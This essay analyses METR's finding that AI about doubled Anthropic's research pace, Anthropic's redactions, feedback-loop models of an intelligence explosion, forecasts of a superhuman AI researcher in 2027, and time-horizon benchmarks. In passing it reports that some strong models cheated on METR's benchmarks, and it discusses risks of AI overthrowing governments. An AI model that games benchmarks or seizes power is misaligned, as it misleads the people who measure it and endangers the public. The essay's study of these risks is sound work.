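In the example with chips, reaching 1.72 would take a labour uplift of about 6. That is half of what staff reported in October and well above what Greenblatt believed in the spring. It seems possible for October, particularly if AI was also saving some chip time, but the evidence about uplift doesn't establish it independently.

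AI still helps mostly by working alongside people. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions matter less, though METR saw signs that these would soon play a larger role. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Such AI is well short of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which by definition needs no human colleagues.

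METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months. It considered limits on new methods, training compute, chips for experiments, and data, and saw no evidence of a significant one. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Some accounts overstate the finding. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further *acceleration*, but METR's empirical finding is about further *progress*. A company can keep improving its models at twice the old rate without speeding up further. But METR separately warns of a significant risk that the pace will increase again.

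### What the redactions do to the case

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and could disclose which findings depended on redacted material.

McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried in full. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said a detailed account of what is driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive. He added that it would also give other companies a plan for going faster, which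 would increase the risks that worry METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety commitments.

His second reason is serious, because if one training method accounts for much of the speedup, publishing it could speed up every competitor. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to treat METR's judgement as that of a single well-informed source. Readers of the public version can't tell whether the separate pieces of evidence METR saw all agree or mostly conflict. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them.

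There is some reason to trust METR's account, because METR had expected to find less acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's opening pages, includes METR's explanation that a clear acceleration would be surprising, because each further improvement gets harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing compute. Most of the staff on the project came to believe in the acceleration anyway after seeing the internal data, although some disagreement remained.

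Anthropic also has reasons both to publicize evidence of fast progress and to play it down. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that the company was about to go public, and such evidence might please investors. But Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, so the same evidence made the company look inconsistent.

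Zvi took the redactions as a hint that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but Anthropic would have had the same reason to redact a useful training method even if it explained only a little of the speedup. Zvi also endorsed Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let someone other than METR and the company read the full report.

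### Is 1.9 too high?

The main difficulty for METR's estimate is that it found an acceleration of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the other companies' scores distort the comparison.

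The first explanation fits two results for Mythos that puzzled people. The model seemed far ahead of schedule on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic data, which the outside estimates had only converted to a scale that also included OpenAI's and Google's models. So Mythos was well above Anthropic's own trend and about level with the industry trend.

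A company that catches up with its competitors will produce this pattern. If the industry's best score rises 10 points a year, a company that starts the year 5 points behind and ends it level has gained 15 points, even though the best score rose no faster than before. Catching up is also easier than leading, because others have already shown what works.

This objection has more force against the early part of the acceleration than the later part. Once a company has caught up, its progress should fall back to the industry's pace. Anthropic's newest internal models pushed the estimate up from 1.7 to 1.9, which is the opposite of what simple catching up would predict. For a forecast of when the first AGI might arrive, though, the acceleration at the frontier matters more than one company's improvement on its own past, so 1.4 deserves more attention than it usually gets. (It may itself be too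 low, if other companies also have better models that they haven't released.)

Before METR's report, Forecasting AI Futures raised the possibility that Anthropic might optimise its models more heavily for its own internal benchmarks, which would make the index rise faster than the models' real ability. METR's second explanation of the 1.4 figure assumes nearly the reverse, that Anthropic tunes less than others do. Independent tests that no company had seen could help to settle this.

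AECI also consists mostly of tasks with easily checked answers, so the doubling may not extend to the open-ended work that most definitions of AGI include. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high, along with the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speedup. For example, if the earlier rate was 8 points a year when 10 would have been normal, a current rate of 15 is 1.9 times the earlier rate but only 1.5 times the normal one.

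METR also has reasons to suspect an underestimate. Some growth rates seem to have increased again recently, which its average over the whole year would hide. AECI has also sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effect on real work. And as AI takes over more research tasks, it should help more.

Outsiders can check a few indirect signs of whether AI is speeding up AI research. Todd suggested watching the price of renting chips, which normally falls by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in the first months of 2026. He had expected such a rise if better methods made each chip more useful, but a surge in demand for AI coding assistants would also raise prices.

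I think AI is likely making Anthropic's progress on checkable tasks 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Very little of the public evidence can narrow that range.

### Anthropic's own account in August

Anthropic had published its own figures three months earlier. Its Risk Report of 14 August, which covers the period up to 15 July, rates the danger from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a post on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before, because its models had reached the top of the scale on the best task-based tests. Those tests can therefore no longer show whether a new model is capable enough to cause concern.

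In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research greatly, but less than twofold. METR also read the private version, where the central estimate was just under 2, according to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

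The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, but it matters because Anthropic ties some of its safety commitments to thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration".

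In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 Risk Report and objected that Anthropic had concentrated on the full automation of research and overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before that point. METR also found the report's staff survey too small and too crudely worded to show much. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

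A similar survey on Mythos Preview shows that such polls can't settle much. Of 18 researchers, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the respondents.

By late September, Anthropic had raised its public estimate. Zvi reports that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, a range that includes METR's later figure but also much lower ones.

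### Counting the work that AI leads

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and people still supervise the work Claude leads.

The index doesn't directly measure how much AI speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work entirely by itself and gave no other help, people would finish in 74% of the time, a labour uplift of 1.35. In the example with chips, that would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.15. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Zvi quotes a projection by Todd that extrapolates the index to nearly full automation by the end of 2027, but the trend is very uncertain because the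 index has grown from almost nothing in six months.

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks still needed someone to step in. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express reports that the company describes its progress as strong. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it doesn't measure how much the intern has sped up OpenAI's research.

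## From faster research to a date in 2027

A forecaster who knows that progress has doubled its old pace still needs to estimate how far AI has to go and whether the pace will keep rising before giving a date for AGI. The table assumes that 2027 starts at METR's estimate of twice the old pace, and shows how much progress the year would bring at different rates of further acceleration, which are invented.

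| Pace during 2027 | Progress, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old pace | 2.0 |
| Doubles once, reaching 4 times | 2.9 |
| Doubles every six months, reaching 8 times | 4.3 |
| Doubles every three months, reaching 32 times | 10.8 |

Cotra's condition for superintelligence within a year, that the acceleration compounds, is what separates the lower rows from the top one.

### When the loop speeds up

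Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in AI research in which a better model supplies more research labour, the extra labour increases the total research effort, and the extra effort produces a better model. Whether the loop speeds up depends on two opposing effects. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of software quality takes more research than the one before. But each doubling also improves the AIs doing the research, so the company gets more research done each month.

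If each doubling of software quality requires f times as much research as the last, and monthly research output grows by a factor of g from one doubling to the next, then each doubling takes f/g times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up only if g is larger than f.

Tom Davidson and others usually apply this condition to a company with fully automated research and a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as good lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so g is 2 if nothing else slows the research. Progress then speeds up only if the next doubling of software quality takes less than twice as much research as the last one did.

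As an illustration, let the first doubling take four months and keep g at 2:

| Research needed for each new doubling | Time it takes | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times the last | 0.8 times the last | 13 months | 18 months |
| 2 times the last | Same as the last | 20 months | 40 months |
| 2.4 times the last | 1.2 times the last | 30 months | 104 months |

In theory, the total time in the top row stays below 20 months however many doublings follow, because 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20. Real software would hit some limit first. In the bottom row, AI still does all of the company's research, but progress slows every year.

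A shortage of chips can move a company from the top row towards the bottom one. If experiments have to wait for computing power, software that is twice as good may raise research output only 1.5 times. With f at 1.6, each doubling then takes about 1.07 times as long as the last, so the loop slows down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* examines this obstacle and the months it takes to train each new generation of models, and finds plausible ways around both. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster on the same chips.

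### What the doubling says about the loop

Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the most severe kind of chip bottleneck, and simple arithmetic supports this. If experiments take a share s of each round of research, and AI saves none of that time, faster labour can't speed up the round by more than a factor of 1/s. METR's figures imply that AI speeds up research roughly 1.7-fold, which is possible only if s is below 59%.

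He still finds it plausible that a chip shortage will slow research a bit later. In the earlier example, where experiments took half of each round, the ceiling was 2, and 1.7 is already most of the way there. Any large further gain would have to come from shorter or better-chosen experiments. He adds that some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs, which a company with a fixed supply of chips couldn't carry out.

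The METR report changed his mind most about the link from better models to more research labour. A moderate rise in capability had produced a surprisingly large rise in useful labour. He thinks some of the speedup came instead from progress being easier than expected, for example through reinforcement learning. He therefore argues that people who doubt that AI caused the speedup should become more optimistic about how much progress research effort produces. This doesn't quite follow, because Anthropic may also have put more chips into experiments, which could explain the speedup without either link being stronger than people thought.

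Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion would follow. He still considers one "far from inevitable".

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on the blog Noahpinion, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress had required more research spending than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which is evidence that f is above 1. Most people who expect an intelligence explosion accept that f is above 1. But the loop requires only that f stay below g, and we can't tell how large g will be from spending data collected when people did nearly all the research.

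Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. That fits METR's estimate, because AI can greatly speed up a company's research while the company still depends on its staff and a growing supply of chips.

### From an acceleration of 1.7 to a date

To get a date from the loop, the AI Futures Project must measure how much AI has to improve. It mainly uses research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. In the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI first becomes an Automated Coder, able to replace a company's entire coding staff, and then a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher.

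Once AI reaches SAR, gains in coding matter less and less because the supply of chips limits experiments. In the fastest simulations, improving research taste is enough to make each doubling of capability quicker than the last. In others, this acceleration fades and the company needs more chips to reach superintelligence. Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the rest are the group's guesses.

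The group's November update starts from an estimate that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one. This matches the earlier calculation from METR's figures (1.9 times overall, with AI causing 80% of the extra speed). In August, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, even when run with Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group.

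Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a SAR would arrive in six ways:

| Method | What it extends into the future | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
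| Davidson's toy model | A loop that accelerates on fixed chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The research taste method assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent rate, with no further acceleration, until its taste matches the best researcher's. This gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

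These dates depend partly on METR's 1.9. When the group published, July was about eight months away and September about ten. If the true pace were 1.4 times the old one, which is METR's figure for all developers together, the same improvement would take 1.9/1.4 times as long, and the dates would move to about October and the end of 2027. At the old pace, they would move to about February and June 2028. So the acceleration brings the forecast forward by seven to nine months. The forecast is otherwise short because of the assumption that AI's taste is already fairly close to the best researchers'. That assumption deserves at least as much scrutiny as the 1.9, because taste is much harder to measure than a benchmark score.

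### How to extrapolate an uplift

The labour uplift method gives the latest date of the six. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had described a simpler version in August, which used coding uplift alone to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive. It tracks uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made coding twice as fast, so AI was adding 1. He thought this amount doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold uplift, with AI adding 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

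The starting point and the doubling time both matter a great deal:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.04 times | 5 months | April 2030 |

Kokotajlo treated 1.04, a result from METR's experiment with developers, as roughly a lower bound. The doubling time of 3.5 months is based on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, the surveys imply that the gain doubles about every two months, but the group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

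Exaggeration by staff doesn't distort the doubling time if it stays constant. For example, if people always report twice their real gain, the reported gain still doubles as often as the real one. The method goes wrong if the exaggeration grows, which could easily happen as staff become more enthusiastic about each new model.

In November the group extrapolated self-reported uplift to a SAR and got a date of mid-2028. It thinks an exponential curve may be too cautious, especially because the method ignores the effect of automation on progress, but that the self-reports may be too optimistic.

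### Anthropic's tasks and the value of a point

Another method extends the trends in an Anthropic graph showing how many of the company's research tasks had reached each level of automation. This gives a SAR in late 2027, again without allowing for any speedup from AI.

The projected date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The share of work Claude leads rose from about 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in February 2028. An S-shaped curve, which climbs fastest in the middle, reaches 99% by about June 2027. Even 100% might not mean a SAR, because people still supervise the work Claude leads, and a SAR needs no supervisors.

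The method based on ECI points starts from the observation that each point of capability now adds more to research speed than it used to. For example, say an extra point made research 2% faster a year ago and makes it 6% faster today. The method assumes that this percentage keeps rising steadily. If the productivity gains that staff report are accurate, it gives a date of December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help 12 months ago, the whole increase must have happened since then, so the trend is steeper and the date moves up to July.

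Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, and therefore a SAR some time in 2027, if there is a software-only singularity, meaning that the loop keeps accelerating without more chips. Davidson considers this far from certain. His model shows how fast progress could be if that condition holds, and shouldn't count as separate evidence that a SAR will arrive in 2027.

### Keeping only the fast simulations

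The filtered model gives the most startling date, February 2027, three months after the group published it. The group ran its existing model many times with different inputs and kept the runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. The date is earlier than the straight line gives because those runs include further acceleration and usually have AI starting with better taste. In the median case, AI's taste had reached that of a median researcher by September 2026.

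The group also tried requiring the acceleration to have been only 1.2 in May. This gave later dates because AI's contribution was growing more slowly in the runs that matched both the May and November figures than in the typical run that matched only the November figure.

This kind of filter treats the 1.7 as known, although METR would not be surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Suppose 4% of the simulations are fast, with an acceleration of 1.7 or more, and the other 96% are slower. If METR's evidence is ten times as likely in a fast world as in a slow one, the fast simulations should get a weight of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.96), or 29%. If it is 100 times as likely, they should get 81%. (Both multipliers are invented.) The filter gives them 100%, which makes the forecast date earlier.

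A bigger problem is that the group had expected the fast simulations to be rare, so the real figure may have reached 1.7 for a reason that the model leaves out. The group looked for explanations of its model's failure but reached no strong conclusions. Until it finds an explanation, the surviving runs are a weak guide to what comes next.

### How quickly the forecasts moved

The group had already been shortening its forecasts throughout 2026, as shown by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and by the August update. The table gives each man's median date, the one he thinks equally likely to be too early or too late:

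| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The November move is larger than it looks because a SAR is harder to build than an Automated Coder. Lifland's median for a SAR had been about 2030. In August he gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder before June 2027 and a 10% chance of none until after October 2070. With uncertainty that wide, strong evidence can reasonably shift a forecast by several years. But the METR report was the biggest single source of the November change, so correcting it could shift the forecast back by about as much.

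The forecasters reached their final view by combining these methods with their own judgement. All of them think a SAR will likely arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

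### From a SAR to AGI

A SAR could replace every researcher at an AI company but be unable to do most other remote jobs. Such a system would still fall short of nearly all the definitions of AGI given earlier.

The group's numbers imply that the remaining gap would probably close quickly. Suppose a SAR has a 75% chance of arriving in 2027 (an invented figure, since the group only calls it likely), and a TED-AI can't arrive before a SAR. If a TED-AI has a 35% chance of arriving by the end of that year, then it does so in 47% of the cases where a SAR arrives. If the chance is 65%, the share is 87%.

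That is a lot to expect in a few months. A SAR that appeared in February 2027 would have ten months left to produce a TED-AI, and one that appeared in September would have under four. Nesov allowed about six months to train a large new model, so the September SAR would have to shorten that process or get the missing skills out of an existing model. In August, the group tried to account for training time by making its model wait for a training run before software improvements take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. In December 2025, Lifland still thought a slow transition more likely. He gave a 30% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance within three, though that is a longer path than the one from SAR to TED-AI.

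Karthik Tadepalli, who had first written an explainer largely agreeing with METR, objects mainly to this step. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that people with long timelines often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but dispute that a TED-AI follows easily, since AI may lack the data to learn skills outside AI research. METR studied only the automation of research, so its report gives those people no reason to change their minds.

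He is right about what METR measured. The AI Futures Project also calls its model's translation from research ability to general ability "very rough". In the earlier custody example, a SAR could write a training program for family lawyers in an afternoon, but it would still need records of real negotiations and some way to tell which settlements worked out. If it takes two years to find out whether a settlement worked, running a million copies of the SAR doesn't shorten the wait.

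The best reply is that a SAR could work on this problem. It might find training methods that need far fewer examples, or build simulations and judges good enough to replace some of the missing feedback. Researchers have made progress on such methods before, and a company with a SAR could try many more ideas. But we can only hope the research would succeed, while the forecast for the SAR itself rests on measurable trends. A TED-AI by the end of 2027 is therefore considerably less certain than a SAR, and the top of the 35–65% range looks hard to justify.

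### Other forecasters

Paul Christiano's forecast concerns a different outcome from the AI Futures Project's and sounds more extreme. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or the government falls. He set out his views in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel and in three days of talks, which *AI #196* calls the Hinton lectures. He wants companies to pause until they are much better at controlling and securing their systems.

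He gives a 1 in 3 chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive in the coming year. A system might manage that through exceptional hacking and planning while failing at many ordinary office jobs, so his forecast can't be read directly as the chance of TED-AI.

Zvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, but not far under. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a realistic possibility. He also notes that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a lot, as the doublings table above shows.

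Patel argues for fast progress by analogy with mathematics. According to the Noahpinion post, he says that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is like mathematics because great persistence can uncover many easy gains that people have missed. The analogy works well for tasks such as speeding up training code, where a program can measure each attempt immediately. It is weaker for a new training method that shows its value only in a large model, because every attempt uses a lot of chips and may take weeks.

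Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the forecasts increasingly conflict with what AI does inside the companies. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on real work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the METR trend or the AI 2027 scenario predicted.

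This is probably the best evidence against a SAR in 2027, since a SAR has to handle the messy tasks too. It doesn't contradict METR, which measured well-specified tasks at a different company. AI could be improving twice as fast on tasks with clear answers but much more slowly on the rest. Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, so outsiders can't tell whether the same gap exists there.

### How independent are the methods?

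The six methods mostly point to 2027, but they share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less convincing than it would be if they were independent. The filtered model uses METR's estimate for Anthropic. The uplift methods use reports from Anthropic's staff, and the automation method uses Anthropic's own ratings of its tasks. The straight line for research taste depends on a recent pace of progress, and METR's report is the main new source for that pace. Davidson's model assumes the growth condition. If Anthropic's progress turned out to be unusual, or its staff's reports too generous, several of the dates would move later.

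The range of results is also a poor measure of the true uncertainty. Five of the six methods give dates in 2027, but each relies on assumptions that aren't apparent from its date. Averaging the dates wouldn't remove an error that all the methods share.

Redactions affect the most important inputs. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind METR's 80% figure. The remaining argument is that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted so long. That is reasonable, but steadily adding chips for experiments could also sustain a faster pace, and Tadepalli considers those chips a likely driver. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful evidence for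 estimating g and therefore for judging whether the loop will speed up.

The published data are also consistent with slower progress. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. If AI causes 80% of that extra slope, its contribution is 1.5 instead of 1.7. The difference matters because a jump from building a larger kind of model doesn't happen every year. This is one forum user's fit to a few points, but it seems to match them well.

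Cotra points to one relevant statement by Anthropic outside METR's report. In the S-1 filing for its stock market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. It defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. False statements in such a filing can have legal consequences, so this is stronger evidence than a blog post, but it comes from the same company and probably from much of the same data.

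The forecasters aren't fully independent either. Cotra works at METR, though not on this report, and is married to Christiano. She thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help with her post, and Kokotajlo's August estimate partly followed Greenblatt's and Lifland's. They may all be right, but because they share evidence and read each other's drafts, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

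Data from a second company would be the most useful addition to the evidence behind these forecasts. If OpenAI's internal records showed AI causing a similar acceleration, a SAR in 2027 would become much more plausible. Naam reads the task data that OpenAI has released so far as evidence against such an acceleration.

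## Abilities that may still be missing

Naam's objection applies to every forecast that extends a benchmark trend to the end of 2027. Benchmarks consist mostly of self-contained tasks with clear answers, and a model can keep improving at those while still lacking something that ordinary jobs require. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that progress may have sped up less on work with hard-to-check answers. Sceptics most often doubt that AI can stay reliable over long tasks, cope with messy work, learn from experience or judge what is worth doing.

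### Reliability over long tasks

The earlier agent, with 99% accuracy per step, had a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If it also noticed and fixed nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 would go wrong for good. Its chance of completing 100 steps would rise to 90% (0.999^100), and it would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000. Better error-catching can therefore let an agent take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, even if its accuracy per step doesn't improve.

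METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how far agents have come. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The curve can be written as

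odds of success = (h / t)^k

Here h is the 50% time horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4.

The horizon has grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In May, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

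The figures for the two Claude models are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes to locate the 50% point, and Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest in the set. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Mythos Preview reached the upper edge of the test's range, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that some of the strongest models also cheated, which makes comparisons even harder.

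*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, reports results from a new test that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. METR had to estimate how long people would need for the longest tasks. If its estimates were double the true times, the true task length would be half a work week, and progress would be about four months behind where it seems to be.

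Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, found the same rate on METR's older test. Before 2024, the rate had been about threefold a year. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

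In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected in May that a model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable. He also noted that the graph covers only software tasks, and that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years. METR's curve can be used to roughly quantify the first objection. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours. With its 50% horizon of 16 hours, that makes k equal to 1, so doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The table applies the same rule to Astra, taking the work week as its 50% horizon, and then assumes another year of tenfold growth.

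| Success rate | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | A year after Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 40 hours | 400 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| 95% | 51 minutes | 2 hours | 21 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 24 minutes | 4 hours |

Only the 16, the 4 and the 40 are published figures, and the bottom rows extend the curve well beyond what METR's data can confirm. They still show how much Marcus's complaint matters, because a model that can complete a week's work half the time may be dependable only on tasks that take less than half an hour.

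But requiring a higher success rate lowers the whole line on METR's chart without flattening it. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the 80% version keeps its exponential shape. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, said in an October 2025 interview with Patel that each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last. He put AGI about a decade away. On METR's curve, going from 90% to 99% at a fixed task length multiplies the odds of success by 11. At the current pace that takes about a year, so two more nines would take about two years, which is slow compared with the most aggressive forecasts but much faster than Karpathy's decade.

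How much reliability AGI needs depends on who catches the mistakes. A commenter under Marcus's post observed that a system with a 50% success rate is transformative for a researcher who reviews every result and throws away the failures, but a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers. AI research is closer to the first case, so a SAR could tolerate many failed runs if it recognised them as failures. A TED-AI would have to match experts in jobs where some mistakes reach the customer.

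A harness can supply part of what is missing by saving the agent's progress, running tests and having a second agent look for errors. Better harnesses and better models have both contributed to the trend. If it continues for another year, agents would complete 100-hour tasks 80% of the time, so a year is probably enough for work like METR's test tasks.

### Work that nobody has tidied up

Much ordinary work differs from METR's test tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes through differences that METR itself has listed: a program can score every METR task, no other agents take part, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. An employee who emails a customer the wrong price can't start over as if it hadn't happened. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

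In September 2026, OpenAI published coding agents' monthly success rates on real tasks from its researchers, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI updated its own in November. Naam calculated from these data, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

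Forecasters often estimate a new model's time horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that every five additional points double the 80% horizon. Naam calculates that this method gives a horizon 33 times as long as the one he found at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The original AI 2027 scenario overshoots his figures by more than 100 times.

Some of the gap comes from how METR and the two companies measure time. METR counts the hours a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the particular field might need as little as a tenth of that. If OpenAI and Google count their own experts' hours, the gaps could be as small as 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold. At one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would close those in six or seven months. At that rate, even the full 33-fold gap would take only five doublings, or a year and a half, to close.

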